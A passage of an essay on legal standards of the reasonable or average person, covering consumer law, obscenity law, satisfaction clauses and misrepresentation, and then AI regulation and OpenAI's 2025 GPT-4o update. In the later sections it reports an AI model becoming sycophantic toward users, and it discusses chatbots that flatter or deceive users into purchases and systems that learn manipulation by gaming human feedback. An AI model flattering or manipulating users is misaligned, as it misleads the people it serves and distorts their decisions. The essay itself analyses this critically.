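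The Directive makes two exceptions to the single average. If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, the judge is the average member of that group. The Directive also protects clearly identifiable groups who are especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", provided the trader could reasonably foresee the effect on them. A court would judge a toy advertisement that works only on small children by its effect on an average small child. An unusually gullible adult doesn't get this protection unless he belongs to a group that the trader could have identified.

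The average-consumer test has since spread beyond the Directive, as Luzak (2020) discusses in *The Steady Creep of an Average*. Courts now use it to decide, for instance, whether a contract's terms are clear enough. The UK kept the test after leaving the EU. Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) notes that equivalent provisions appear in the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024.

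### A loan with insurance attached

Between January 2015 and July 2018 the Italian lender Compass Banca offered its loan customers insurance against events unrelated to the loan, such as ill health. The policy was optional, but customers signed both contracts at the same time. Italy's competition authority thought this led people to believe they couldn't have one without the other, and asked the bank to leave seven days between the two signatures. The bank refused. It offered instead to contact customers a week after they signed to confirm that they still wanted the policy, and to pay that week's premium itself.

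A customer who did nothing for a week would have no insurance under the authority's plan, but under the bank's she would already have signed for it. The authority rejected the bank's offer and in 2019 fined the bank 4.7 million euros for an aggressive commercial practice.

The case (C-646/22) reached the European Court of Justice after the bank appealed to Italy's Council of State. The Italian judges asked whether the average consumer was *homo economicus*, who in economic theory gathers all the relevant information and weighs it correctly. If so, the way the bank presented its offer could hardly have affected that consumer's choice. The alternative was "bounded rationality", the theory that people decide on limited information, process it imperfectly and choose differently depending on how the same options are presented, which psychologists call the framing effect.

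In his non-binding opinion to the Court, Advocate General Emiliou argued that "reasonably" observant doesn't mean "perfectly" or even "particularly" observant. In his view, the same consumer can be rational about some purchases and not about others, such as those made compulsively or under emotional stress. He also pointed out that the EU would have had no reason to pass the Directive if consumers always acted rationally.

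In November 2024 the Court reached a similar conclusion without using the economists' terms. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, explain how it interpreted both parts of the formula. A "reasonably well-informed" consumer knows what people can generally be expected to know. The commentary *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) adds that this knowledge doesn't include facts specific to the transaction, so a trader can't blame her for not discovering what he should have told her. In Pettit's terms, her ignorance of those facts is a limiting factor, and the law makes the trader responsible for removing it. A "reasonably observant and circumspect" consumer can still have cognitive biases. In an earlier case about fruit tea, for example, the Court had accepted that pictures on a packet could mislead people even when the ingredients list was correct.

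The risk of a bias isn't enough to make a practice unfair, however. A court or authority must find it "duly established" that the practice, in the particular circumstances, materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour. The Court didn't say what evidence would establish this. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 borrowers buy the policy when the bank offers it with the loan, but only 250 do when the bank offers it a week later. The timing affects sales, but this doesn't prove distortion, which the Directive defines as impairing a person's ability to make an *informed* decision. Some borrowers may want the insurance but not another appointment.

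The authority would learn more by asking borrowers, as they sign, whether they could have the loan without the policy. If 40% of those who bought the policy said no, the authority would have evidence that those borrowers had acted on a false belief. A judge would still have to decide whether a reasonably observant borrower could make that mistake. As with the egg poll, evidence about real people can inform the test without settling it.

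The Court also held that the framing was not always aggressive, because it doesn't by itself put pressure on anyone, though it could still be misleading. The Court observed that someone applying for a loan is usually in need, faces complicated contracts and has little time to decide, which are facts about her situation rather than her psychology. If an authority establishes that the practice is unfair, it may order a pause between the signatures, as long as no equally effective measure would restrict the trader less. In July 2025 the Council of State ruled that framing is not in itself an aggressive practice, according to a digest from Giustizia Amministrativa, the Italian administrative courts' website.

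Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, welcomes the room the judgment leaves for biases but objects that the Court never explained what other "constraints" on decision-making count. Hinrichs and De Hert think the standard of proof is high and expect national courts to apply it differently. *Who is the average consumer?* argues that judges are really deciding how much protection consumers should have, which they cannot determine by measuring behaviour. I think this is right, and it makes "reasonably" similar to Wright's "morally suitable", because both put part of the verdict into the description of the person whose reactions count.

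### American shoppers and British buyers

US law once protected even very careless shoppers. In 1944 a federal appeals court let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stop Clairol from advertising that its hair dye coloured hair permanently, because a customer might think it would colour hair that hadn't grown yet. The court found it hard to believe that anyone was so credulous, but deferred to the FTC. By 1963 the FTC was less protective. It said that a few misguided people might think all Danish pastry came from Denmark, but that this didn't make it deceptive to sell Danish pastry made in America.

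Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the agency must show that a claim is likely to mislead a consumer "acting reasonably in the circumstances" about something that matters to her choice. As in Europe, if a company aims its claims at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond. The statement's example is the terminally ill, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims about cures.

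The American test, though, openly allows reasonable people to disagree. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one, even if only a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers read it that way. If a fifth of the reasonable people who read the egg label thought the hens ate only the six cereals, the FTC could call the label deceptive without deciding what the average reader thought. The European test is based on one typical reaction, although a national court may still decide that a misled minority is large enough to count.

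British sales law uses an imagined judge for the goods themselves. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, goods must meet the standard that a reasonable person would consider satisfactory, taking account of their description, price and other relevant circumstances. The Act lists qualities this person may consider, including appearance and finish, safety, durability, and freedom from minor defects. The test is closer to an olive oil panel checking for rancidity than to a critic ranking poems. A buyer has a good claim if a poetry book arrives with forty blank pages, but probably not if she just finds the poems dull.

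The reasonable person in a British court has to know the price, one of the items on the list, because it helps determine what a buyer can expect. In *Clegg v Andersson* (2003), a dispute over a new yacht whose keel was too heavy, Lady Justice Hale said that a customer might be entitled to expect an expensive, high-quality product to be perfect or nearly so. In the blind wine tastings that Goldstein and colleagues analysed, by contrast, the organisers hid prices so that they couldn't influence the ratings. Price is treated differently because the tasters were judging only the wine, while the court is judging whether the buyer got what she paid for.

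The reasonable person also needs to know the background. In *Bramhill v Edwards* (2004), a couple had bought an American motorhome that was 102 inches wide, two inches over the legal limit on British roads. The Court of Appeal said that the relevant person was a reasonable one in the buyer's position, with the buyer's knowledge, rather than an outsider unacquainted with the deal. Many equally wide vehicles were in use and the authorities mostly turned a blind eye, so the couple hadn't proved that such a person would find theirs unsatisfactory. An outsider who knew only the legal limit might have reached the opposite verdict. The price, the background and any defect the seller pointed out beforehand count whether or not they make the buyer happier. (Some contracts instead make one party's personal satisfaction the test.)

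### Two judges for one magazine

US obscenity law uses two different judges for the same work. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the Supreme Court considered the conviction of Marvin Miller, who had posted unsolicited advertisements for sexually explicit books. One envelope reached a restaurant, where the manager opened it with his mother. The Court held that a work is obscene only if it meets all three of these conditions:

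- the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (unhealthy or shameful) interest in sex
- it depicts sexual conduct, as state law defines it, in a patently offensive way
- taken as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Juries judge offensiveness by community standards too. The Court thought it unrealistic to make people in Maine or Mississippi accept what people in Las Vegas or New York would tolerate, so the same magazine can be offensive in one state and not in another. In 1978 the Court ruled that jurors should not count children as part of the community, although they could count unusually sensitive adults.

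*Miller* didn't say who should judge a work's value. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), after police in Rockford arrested two bookshop attendants for selling sexually explicit magazines. The trial judges had told the juries to decide how ordinary adults in Illinois would see the magazines' value. The Court said this was a mistake because a work's value does not vary from place to place with local acceptance. Jurors should instead ask whether a *reasonable person* would find serious value in the work. Justice White added that a work can pass this test even if only a minority of the population sees its value.

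So offensiveness depends on a community's reactions, while value is supposed to be independent of local opinion, which protects an experimental novel from a town that hates it. But the Court didn't explain what the reasonable person finds in the novel that her neighbours miss. If she detects a value that is already there, she is like the engineer inspecting a bridge. If her approval *gives* the novel its value, we need to know what makes her approval better than theirs, which is Enoch's question about ideal critics.

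Justice Scalia agreed with the result but doubted that reasonableness had much to do with taste. He said that the reasonable man might have to be replaced by a "man of tolerably good taste", and took this as proof that there was no workable standard. Hume, however, thought that good judges could set a standard of taste. Justice Stevens, who dissented, thought that the law should protect a work if *some* reasonable people could find serious value in it. His rule requires only one such reader, whereas the earlier definition of "good" required every ideal judge to approve. The weaker requirement makes sense if wrongly banning a valuable book is worse than allowing a worthless one.

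### What do people mean by "reasonable"?

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the reasonable person does what most people do or what people ought to do. In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018), Kevin Tobia tested how ordinary people use the word "reasonable". He asked participants for the average, ideal and reasonable amounts of things that matter in law, such as lawyers' fees, loan interest rates and the number of days to accept a contract offer. For the time before a criminal trial, the mean answers were an average delay of 17 weeks, an ideal delay of 7 weeks and a reasonable delay of 10 weeks.

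The reasonable figure tended to fall between the other two, and using both predicted it better than using either alone. Tobia concludes that reasonableness is a hybrid of what is common and what is good. For the trial delay, 10 weeks lies three-tenths of the way from the ideal to the average:

> reasonable = (0.7 × ideal) + (0.3 × average) = (0.7 × 7) + (0.3 × 17) = 10 weeks

If people kept these weights while courts slowed down until the average delay was 27 weeks, the reasonable delay would rise to 13 weeks. The standard would change partly with common practice, even if nobody thought longer delays were better. A company that got everyone used to flattering chatbots might raise the reasonable amount of flattery in the same way, though Tobia didn't test this.

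The three means don't prove that any individual combines the average and the ideal. The mean would also have been 10 weeks if 70% of participants had answered with the ideal and 30% with the average. This difference matters in court because jurors who each hold a hybrid standard might agree quickly, while jurors split between the two standards would be arguing about what the question means.

Surveys of this sort are slow and expensive, so Yonathan Arbel has tried asking language models instead. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), he repeated three published experiments on lay judgements of negligence, consent and contracts, using simulated participants who made nearly 10,000 decisions. The models reproduced some results that differ from what legal textbooks teach. Like the human participants, they put more weight on whether other people take a precaution than on whether its benefits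 exceed its costs. They also judged hidden fees to be more enforceable than fair.

These results suggest that a model can provide something like a cheap opinion poll. But its training data may have included descriptions of the original experiments, which would make repeating them an easier test than predicting people's reactions to a new case. A model could also reproduce the difference between two groups' average answers without getting the range of opinion right, and an FTC lawyer looking for a significant minority would need that range.

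Arbel proposes using the simulations to check judges' intuitions, so that a judge who departs from lay opinion would have to justify doing so. This fits the role the Court of Justice gave polls in the egg case. *Who is the average consumer?* goes further and warns against reducing the average consumer to an empirical estimate, even one made with AI's help. Even if a court could predict perfectly what people would say about the bank's insurance offer, it would still have to decide how careful they should have been.

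### When an AI system does the influencing

The EU's AI Act borrows the Directive's idea of distortion and applies it to a different set of people. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in harmful ways. The two rules overlap like this:

| | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) |
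|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour? | the average consumer, or the average member of a group | a person or group of persons |
| What happens to them? | the practice appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision | the same |
| What must follow? | a transactional decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken | any decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken |
| Must there be harm? | no separate requirement | significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

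Suppose a chatbot's compliments about a user's poem persuade her to renew a cheap subscription. The AI Act would probably not apply even if the compliments impaired her judgement, because losing a few euros isn't significant harm. Consumer law might apply, but only if the compliments would also distort an average user's decision. Now suppose a chatbot uses deceptive techniques to persuade one isolated man to hand over his savings. The AI Act's wording could cover this even if the average consumer would have ended the conversation. Neither rule depends on whether the person enjoyed the conversation.

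The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission published non-binding guidelines that month, in which it uses consumer law to interpret "material distortion" and excludes lawful persuasion from the ban. It also recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its developer intending this, for example by gaming human feedback.

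Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that harmfully exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. The kind of need that brought borrowers to Compass Banca could in principle count as such a vulnerability, though the harm would again have to be significant.

While the European Commission was preparing a reform of EU consumer law, several organisations debated whether to keep the average-consumer test. *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European consumer group BEUC, asks for a definition that reflects everyone's potential vulnerability online. Conventus Law reports that the Dutch consumer authority proposed that the law state that consumers have limited time and attention and often use mental shortcuts. But *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds no need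 for a fundamental change and suggests adding the recent case law to the new law's introductory recitals.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 Directive. According to the Commission's explanatory memorandum, the act would keep the substance of the old general rule. It would also ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and let the Commission add to a list of designs that are always unfair, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The act is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions on it.

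The proposal would change who counts as vulnerable under Article 5(3) by replacing the phrase about infirmity, age and credulity with one that also covers any "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. The reader who buried her father last month could now count as vulnerable, even if she was an average consumer before his death. If a company used her grief to sell her a subscription to daily elegies, a court might judge the offer by its effect on recently bereaved people, without having to decide whether grief had made her a worse reader of the poems.

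## What if a contract makes one person's satisfaction the test?

Buyers and sellers can use a satisfaction clause instead of leaving quality to a reasonable person. Under such a clause, the buyer owes nothing unless a particular person, usually the buyer, is satisfied with the work. This is the actual-user standard with a single user, so whether the seller of a picture has done enough can depend on how one person feels when looking at it.

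### A portrait of a dead child

In the 1870s, a seller named Gibson asked a man named Cranage to let him make an enlarged portrait of Cranage's dead daughter from a small photograph. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Gibson v. Cranage* (1878), Cranage testified that he objected at first. Gibson urged him to agree, saying there was no risk because Cranage wouldn't have to take the picture or pay for it unless it satisfied him in every respect.

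Cranage saw the finished picture and disliked it. Gibson couldn't get a clear account of what was wrong, so he sent it back to the artist for changes. The next day he received a letter from Cranage cancelling the order. When the altered picture arrived, Cranage refused to look at it. He finally examined it during the trial and found the same faults.

Gibson sued for the price and lost. The judges accepted that the picture might be excellent and that Cranage perhaps ought to have liked it. But the agreement made him "the only person who had the right to decide". They added that a person may find a portrait unsatisfactory without being able to say clearly why.

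The judgment settles only whether Gibson had done what he promised, not whether the portrait was good. Cranage's satisfaction was the test of that promise, so an art critic couldn't rebut it. Other judges have treated portraits more like bridges. In *Francois v. Ocks* (1854), the New York Court of Common Pleas said that a portrait painter must produce a good likeness, and it let the trial justice decide from conflicting evidence whether the painter had. Cranage's dislike may also have been good evidence of a poor likeness, since he knew his daughter's face better than most witnesses could, but the Michigan judges didn't need to rely on that.

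### When a reasonable person replaces the buyer

Most American courts don't give every buyer Cranage's freedom. They follow section 228 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law by the American Law Institute that has great influence but isn't itself law. In plainer words, the section comes to this:

> If a buyer has to pay only if he is satisfied, a court should prefer to read the contract as requiring the satisfaction of a reasonable person in his position, as long as it is practical to determine whether such a person would be satisfied.

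This is only a preference about how to read unclear contracts. In *Satisfaction and Posner's Morin Opinion*, Brewer (2007) points to the official comment on the section. Under that comment, if the agreement leaves no doubt that it requires only honest satisfaction, an honestly dissatisfied buyer needn't pay, even if he is being unreasonable.

Courts often choose the test according to the type of work. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), the California Supreme Court said the reasonable-person test applies to commercial value or quality, operative fitness and mechanical utility. For matters of taste, such as portraits, literary articles and plays, courts ask only whether the buyer's dissatisfaction is honest.

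Brewer objects that this division can't handle a Bauhaus chair, which has to be both useful and beautiful. He finds a contradiction in the version that Indiana's courts use:

1. If a contract involves usefulness that other knowledgeable people can judge, the reasonable-person test applies.
2. If a contract involves personal taste, the honesty test applies.
3. Only one of the two tests can apply to a contract.

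The chair meets the conditions in both 1 and 2, so the three rules can't all hold. Section 228 avoids the contradiction because it concerns what a court can find out, not what kind of thing the buyer ordered. Giving up the third rule would also avoid it. A judge could then ask a reasonable person whether the chair is strong enough and ask the buyer whether he likes how it looks.

### The factory wall

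In *Morin v. Baystone*, the judges had to decide which test applied to the look of a factory. General Motors had hired Baystone Construction to extend a Chevrolet plant in Muncie, Indiana, and Baystone hired Morin Building Products to put up the aluminium walls. The contract required a "mill finish" to match the existing walls. It gave General Motors' representative the final decision on "artistic effect". General Motors was also to settle disputes about quality, based on the requirement that all work be first class.

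Morin's walls didn't look uniform in bright sunlight from a sharp angle. The representative rejected them, Baystone had another firm replace them, and Morin sued for the $23,000 it was still owed. The trial judge told the jury to ask whether General Motors, as a reasonable person, *should* have been satisfied, and Morin won.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld that instruction in *Morin Bldg. Products Co., Inc. v. Baystone Const., Inc* (1983). Judge Richard Posner's opinion, much of which Whitney reproduces in *Morin Building Products Inc. v. Baystone Construction Inc*, contrasts the walls with Cranage's portrait. A man who orders a portrait wants one that pleases him, not a jury, "even a jury of connoisseurs". But a factory isn't usually meant to be beautiful, and General Motors had ordered unpainted metal. The trade itself defines mill finish as not uniform.

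Posner was trying to work out what the companies would have agreed to if they had foreseen the dispute. He denied that he was protecting a weak seller from a bad bargain. A seller who depends on a buyer's whim will want more money. Suppose a contractor would build a wall for $100,000 if payment were certain. If there were a one-in-five chance that the buyer would reject sound work and pay nothing, the contractor would have to charge $125,000 to expect the same income (0.8 × $125,000 = $100,000). Posner thought General Motors had little use for the freedom to reject work on a whim and wouldn't have paid extra for it.

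The words "artistic effect" were the main obstacle to this reading. Posner pointed out that they came from condition 17 of a general-purpose form and applied only "if within the terms of the Contract Documents". He admitted that the judges were guessing and didn't know how much General Motors had cared about the walls' appearance when it signed.

Brewer finds the guess unconvincing. Companies use standard forms to fix important terms in advance, and the seventeenth condition can matter as much as the third. General Motors may have been powerful enough to impose its taste on Morin without paying extra, and the court had no evidence about the price of similar jobs. He also thinks Posner, whose argument relies on what companies usually want from a factory, overlooked a sentence in the contract that ruled out comparison with what is usual in other buildings. This last objection is weaker than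 it looks, because the sentence follows the demand for first-class work and may mean only that Morin couldn't excuse poor work by showing that other builders' work was just as bad.

Even on Brewer's reading, the companies' agreement decides whose reaction counts. This makes it easy to answer Enoch's question of why anyone should replace an actual judge with an improved one. A buyer and seller may do so because the seller charges less when a reasonable person decides. Posner also accepted that the representative could have rejected the walls unreasonably if the companies had really meant to let his private taste decide.

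### What honesty rules out

Even if the jury instruction had been wrong, Morin wouldn't have lost automatically. A new trial would have decided whether the representative really was dissatisfied. Courts insist on honesty partly because a buyer who could refuse to pay for any reason would have promised nothing, and a contract normally needs a promise on each side. With the honesty requirement, the buyer has promised to pay if he likes the work.

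The Restatement's examples, which Open Casebook's *Breach* reprints, show what an honest judgement requires. A builder agrees to repair a building for $20,000, due once the owner's architect is satisfied and issues a certificate. The builder finishes, but the architect refuses to issue it.

| Why the architect refuses | Must the owner pay? |
|---|---|
| He honestly thinks the work is poor, though other experts disagree | No |
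| He admits he is satisfied but still won't issue the certificate | Yes |
| He hasn't inspected the work properly and gives no reasons | Yes, if he ought reasonably to have been satisfied |
| He has made a gross mistake about the facts | Yes, if he ought reasonably to have been satisfied |
| The owner persuaded him to refuse, though the repairs were complete | Yes |

So the architect may have odd standards, but he has to look at the work, get the basic facts right and report what he really thinks. In Pettit's terms, the rules remove a few gross limiting factors and at least one perturbing factor, the owner's interference. They don't make him an ideal observer, or even an average architect. A reasonable person decides only when the architect has failed to form the kind of judgement the contract required.

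Cranage could refuse to look at the altered portrait without breaking the rule about inspection because he had already examined the picture once, disliked it and cancelled the order. Gibson had no clear right to a second attempt. A publisher, however, may have to give an author one. In *Dell Pub. Co., Inc. v. Whedon* (1984), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York let an author keep $14,000 in advances because the publisher had rejected her manuscript without giving her a chance to revise it with editorial help.

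Feigned dissatisfaction is harder to prove than a failure to inspect, because only the buyer knows what he felt and courts have to rely on what he said and did. The California Court of Appeal's *Locke v. Warner Bros., Inc.* (1997) concerned a 1990 deal between the studio and the actor and director Sondra Locke, made as she settled a lawsuit against her former partner, Clint Eastwood. Warner agreed to pay her $250,000 a year for three years for the first look at her film projects, and another $750,000 whether or not it used her as a director. It paid all $1.5 million but developed none of her projects. Locke hadn't known that Eastwood had agreed to reimburse the studio if her projects came to nothing.

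One witness testified that a Warner executive had told him, "we're not going to work with her" and "That's Clint's deal." The trial judge dismissed Locke's claims because courts shouldn't second-guess a studio's creative decisions. The appeal judges agreed that they couldn't review whether Warner's taste was reasonable, but said they could ask whether it had any honest opinion of her proposals. They sent that question and her fraud claim to trial. They said paying her in full wasn't enough because the deal also gave her a chance to make films and advance her career.

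A buyer may also be honestly unhappy, but with the wrong thing. If he commissions a portrait for $2,000 and then finds a painter who charges $500, he regrets the price, not the picture. Rafael Chodos, a California lawyer, spent over 3,600 hours writing a legal treatise. According to Quimbee's *Chodos v. West Publishing Co*, the publisher admitted that the manuscript was "high quality" but rejected it mainly for marketing and economic reasons. FWRV's *Publisher Breached Contract* reports that a federal appeals court ruled for Chodos in 2002. His contract let the publisher reject a manuscript for deficient form and content, but not for a change in its business plans.

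The novelist John Nance was less successful with a similar complaint. He argued that his publishers had rejected *Blackout* partly because his two previous books had sold badly. His contract let them reject a manuscript they found "unacceptable for any reason", though FWRV's *Publisher Did Not Act in Bad Faith* notes that they still had to act in good faith. Publishers Weekly's *Nance Loses Manuscript Appeal* (2003) reports that the trial judge ruled against him because he hadn't proved that their reasons were financial rather than editorial. Chodos had the advantage that his publisher had praised his work. In practice, a buyer with a bad motive is fairly safe if he says only that he dislikes the work.

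Some contracts avoid the honesty requirement. In the California Court of Appeal's *Third Story Music, Inc* (1995), a record company had the right to sell Tom Waits's songs or, if it chose, not to sell them. The judges refused to add a duty of good faith because the contract expressly allowed the company to do nothing and the company had paid a substantial sum for that choice.

### When a false statement wins approval

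The judges in Gibson's case said they would hold people to a satisfaction clause if the agreement was free of "fraud or mistake". Suppose Gibson had falsely told Cranage that a famous portraitist had made the enlargement, and Cranage had then admired it, agreed to buy it and paid. His satisfaction would have been genuine, but it might not have bound him.

American law generally lets a buyer cancel a contract if a false statement led him to agree to it and he was justified in relying on it. The statement must have been either a deliberate lie or an error about something important. He returns what he bought and gets his money back, usually without having to show that it was worth less than he paid. The contract is "voidable", which means that it stands unless he cancels it. If he learns the truth and keeps the picture, he normally loses the right to cancel. Under this rule, the actual Cranage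 can choose again once he knows the facts, and a court doesn't have to work out what a better-informed Cranage would have felt. By then, though, he may want his money back for reasons that have nothing to do with the portraitist.

A misled buyer may instead keep what he bought and claim damages. Traditionally, he must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, but some courts require less. Rapp (1957), in *Torts*, discusses an Ohio case in which house buyers were told by their broker that the walls were tile. The walls were earth, clay and straw under a thin layer of imitation stone. The broker reasonably believed what he said, but the Ohio Supreme Court held that the buyers didn't have to prove he knew it was false.

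Flattery is harder to fit into these rules, because a compliment is usually an opinion and courts expect buyers to discount a seller's opinions. The best-known American case is *Vokes v. Arthur Murray, Inc* (1968), decided by the Florida District Court of Appeal. Audrey Vokes, a 51-year-old widow, wanted to become an accomplished dancer. According to LexPlug's *Vokes v. Arthur Murray, Inc*, the staff of her dance studio kept telling her that she had grace and poise and was improving rapidly. Her first month of lessons cost $14.50, and over the next 16 months the studio sold her 14 more courses for a total of $31,090.45, according to Quimbee's *Vokes v. Arthur Murray, Inc*. Her complaint alleged that she had no aptitude for dancing and had trouble hearing the beat.

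The trial judge dismissed Vokes's complaint, but the appeal judges let it go to trial, without deciding whether the studio had lied. They reasoned that an opinion can count as a statement of fact when the speaker knows much more about the subject than the listener, who can't find out the truth as easily. A dance teacher who tells a pupil that she is improving is giving an expert's report on what the lessons have achieved.

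If the teachers had only praised her smile, she would have had a much weaker case. The compliments might have made her enjoy the lessons just as much and buy just as many, but the teachers would have said nothing false about what she was buying. Misrepresentation requires a false statement, so it doesn't cover every influence that distorts a buyer's reaction. (Other rules can apply if someone abuses a position of trust or puts unfair pressure on the buyer.) For the same reason, a user who pays for the goldfish poem after a compliment on her imagination probably can't get her money back. She would have a better claim if she had paid for a year of writing lessons because the chatbot falsely told her that her own poems were getting better.

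## How much does the verdict on AI output depend on who judges it?

A satisfaction clause in a contract names one person who must be satisfied. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, about 500 million people were using the service each week, and no contract specified which of them OpenAI had to satisfy. The company consulted several groups of judges, which disagreed with each other.

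### The GPT-4o update

Before releasing a new version of a model, OpenAI runs automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, along with safety tests. In-house experts also spend a long time talking to it, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". A small group of users then tries it in an A/B test, which records their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they use it.

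The April update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the new reward signal based on users' clicks. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well in automated tests, and trial users liked it. The experts who had doubts didn't explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy.

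The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough evidence to change the model's standing instructions overnight. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's two accounts of the episode suggest different standards for judging the launch a mistake. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Users would still be the judges, but the company would ask them later. In the second, published on 2 May, OpenAI appeals to the Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. By that standard, the launch would have been wrong even if users had stayed happy, and the experts were better judges because they knew the Model Spec well.

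These standards conflict when someone enjoys flattery for years. The second account also mentions mental health and emotional over-reliance, which are less a matter of what the user enjoys, since a person can love a chatbot that is bad for him.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on such expert impressions, even when A/B tests look good. The expert testers' unease was justified this time, but one case can't show how reliable their impressions are. We would also need to know how often they had said an update felt off when it turned out to be fine.

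### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. It reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology.

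OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It acknowledged that some subscribers had preferred the model's conversational style and warmth. ITPro reports that this feedback shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by its low usage. *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that 0.1% of users chose the model on any given day. But OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers, so most users couldn't choose it. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice.

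Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, describes people trying to recreate GPT-4o for themselves. Their campaign, Keep4o, was still active in October, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. One supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but keep its training data and methods private. He compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports on a study in which some users of AI companions grieved when their companion's personality changed.

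Many of these people had used GPT-4o for months, so it is hard to dismiss their affection as short-term feedback. But their affection doesn't vindicate the April update, because OpenAI had withdrawn that version long before the campaign began. Strong attachment also doesn't show which qualities of the model they valued. The supporter who wanted the weights praised the model for keeping up with his gestures and jokes in a live video conversation, while The Decoder says it was known for a people-pleasing style. People could have signed the same petition for either reason.

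### Trained writers and other readers

Chatbot users judge the chatbot's company as well as its writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested reactions to the writing alone. They asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, with 20 sample passages from each author. For 30 living authors, they also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on each author's complete works.

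Readers saw a human passage and an AI passage without labels and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they chose the one closer to the original author's style. The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online.

| Passage and question | Trained writers who chose AI | General readers who chose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI: better written? | 27% | 57% |
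| Prompted AI: closer in style? | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned AI: better written? | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned AI: closer in style? | 74% | 80% |

The paper gives the percentages for fine-tuned AI directly. Those for prompted AI follow from its odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If p is the probability of choosing AI:

> odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

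When judging quality, trained writers chose the human passage over the prompted AI passage about 73% of the time. The odds ratio was 0.13, which is easy to misread as an eightfold preference for human writing.

Most trained writers preferred the human passages to those from the prompted models, while most general readers preferred the AI passages. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned model's passages, general readers by a larger margin.

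But the general readers barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the quality of the prompted passages was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. A publisher with a large audience might profit from a 57% majority, but a single reader can learn almost nothing from it about which passage she will prefer. The trained writers' agreement on quality rose to 0.67 for the fine-tuned passages. They chose AI only 58% of the time for these passages, so they must have agreed largely about particular passages, and not just about whether AI writes well.

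Clichés explain part of the difference between the groups. A detection program identified 97% of the prompted AI passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted passages, trained writers tended to reject those the program rated most machine-like, and cliché density accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers were much less bothered. Hume would say the writers had the practice to notice what others missed.

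But he would also disqualify an author's rivals, and these judges came from the same group that wrote the human passages. They may have recognised some AI passages and marked them down for being AI-written. Fine-tuning removed most of the clichés and most of the clues to who wrote each passage, so the writers could have changed their verdict for either reason.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report that general readers and trained writers, taken together, preferred the fine-tuned model's writing more often than not for 28 of the 30 authors. But 21 general readers and only three trained writers judged each pair, so the combined figure mostly reflects the general readers' taste. All three models are now several generations old, so the experiment is better evidence about readers than about how well AI can write today.

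### Ranking models by votes

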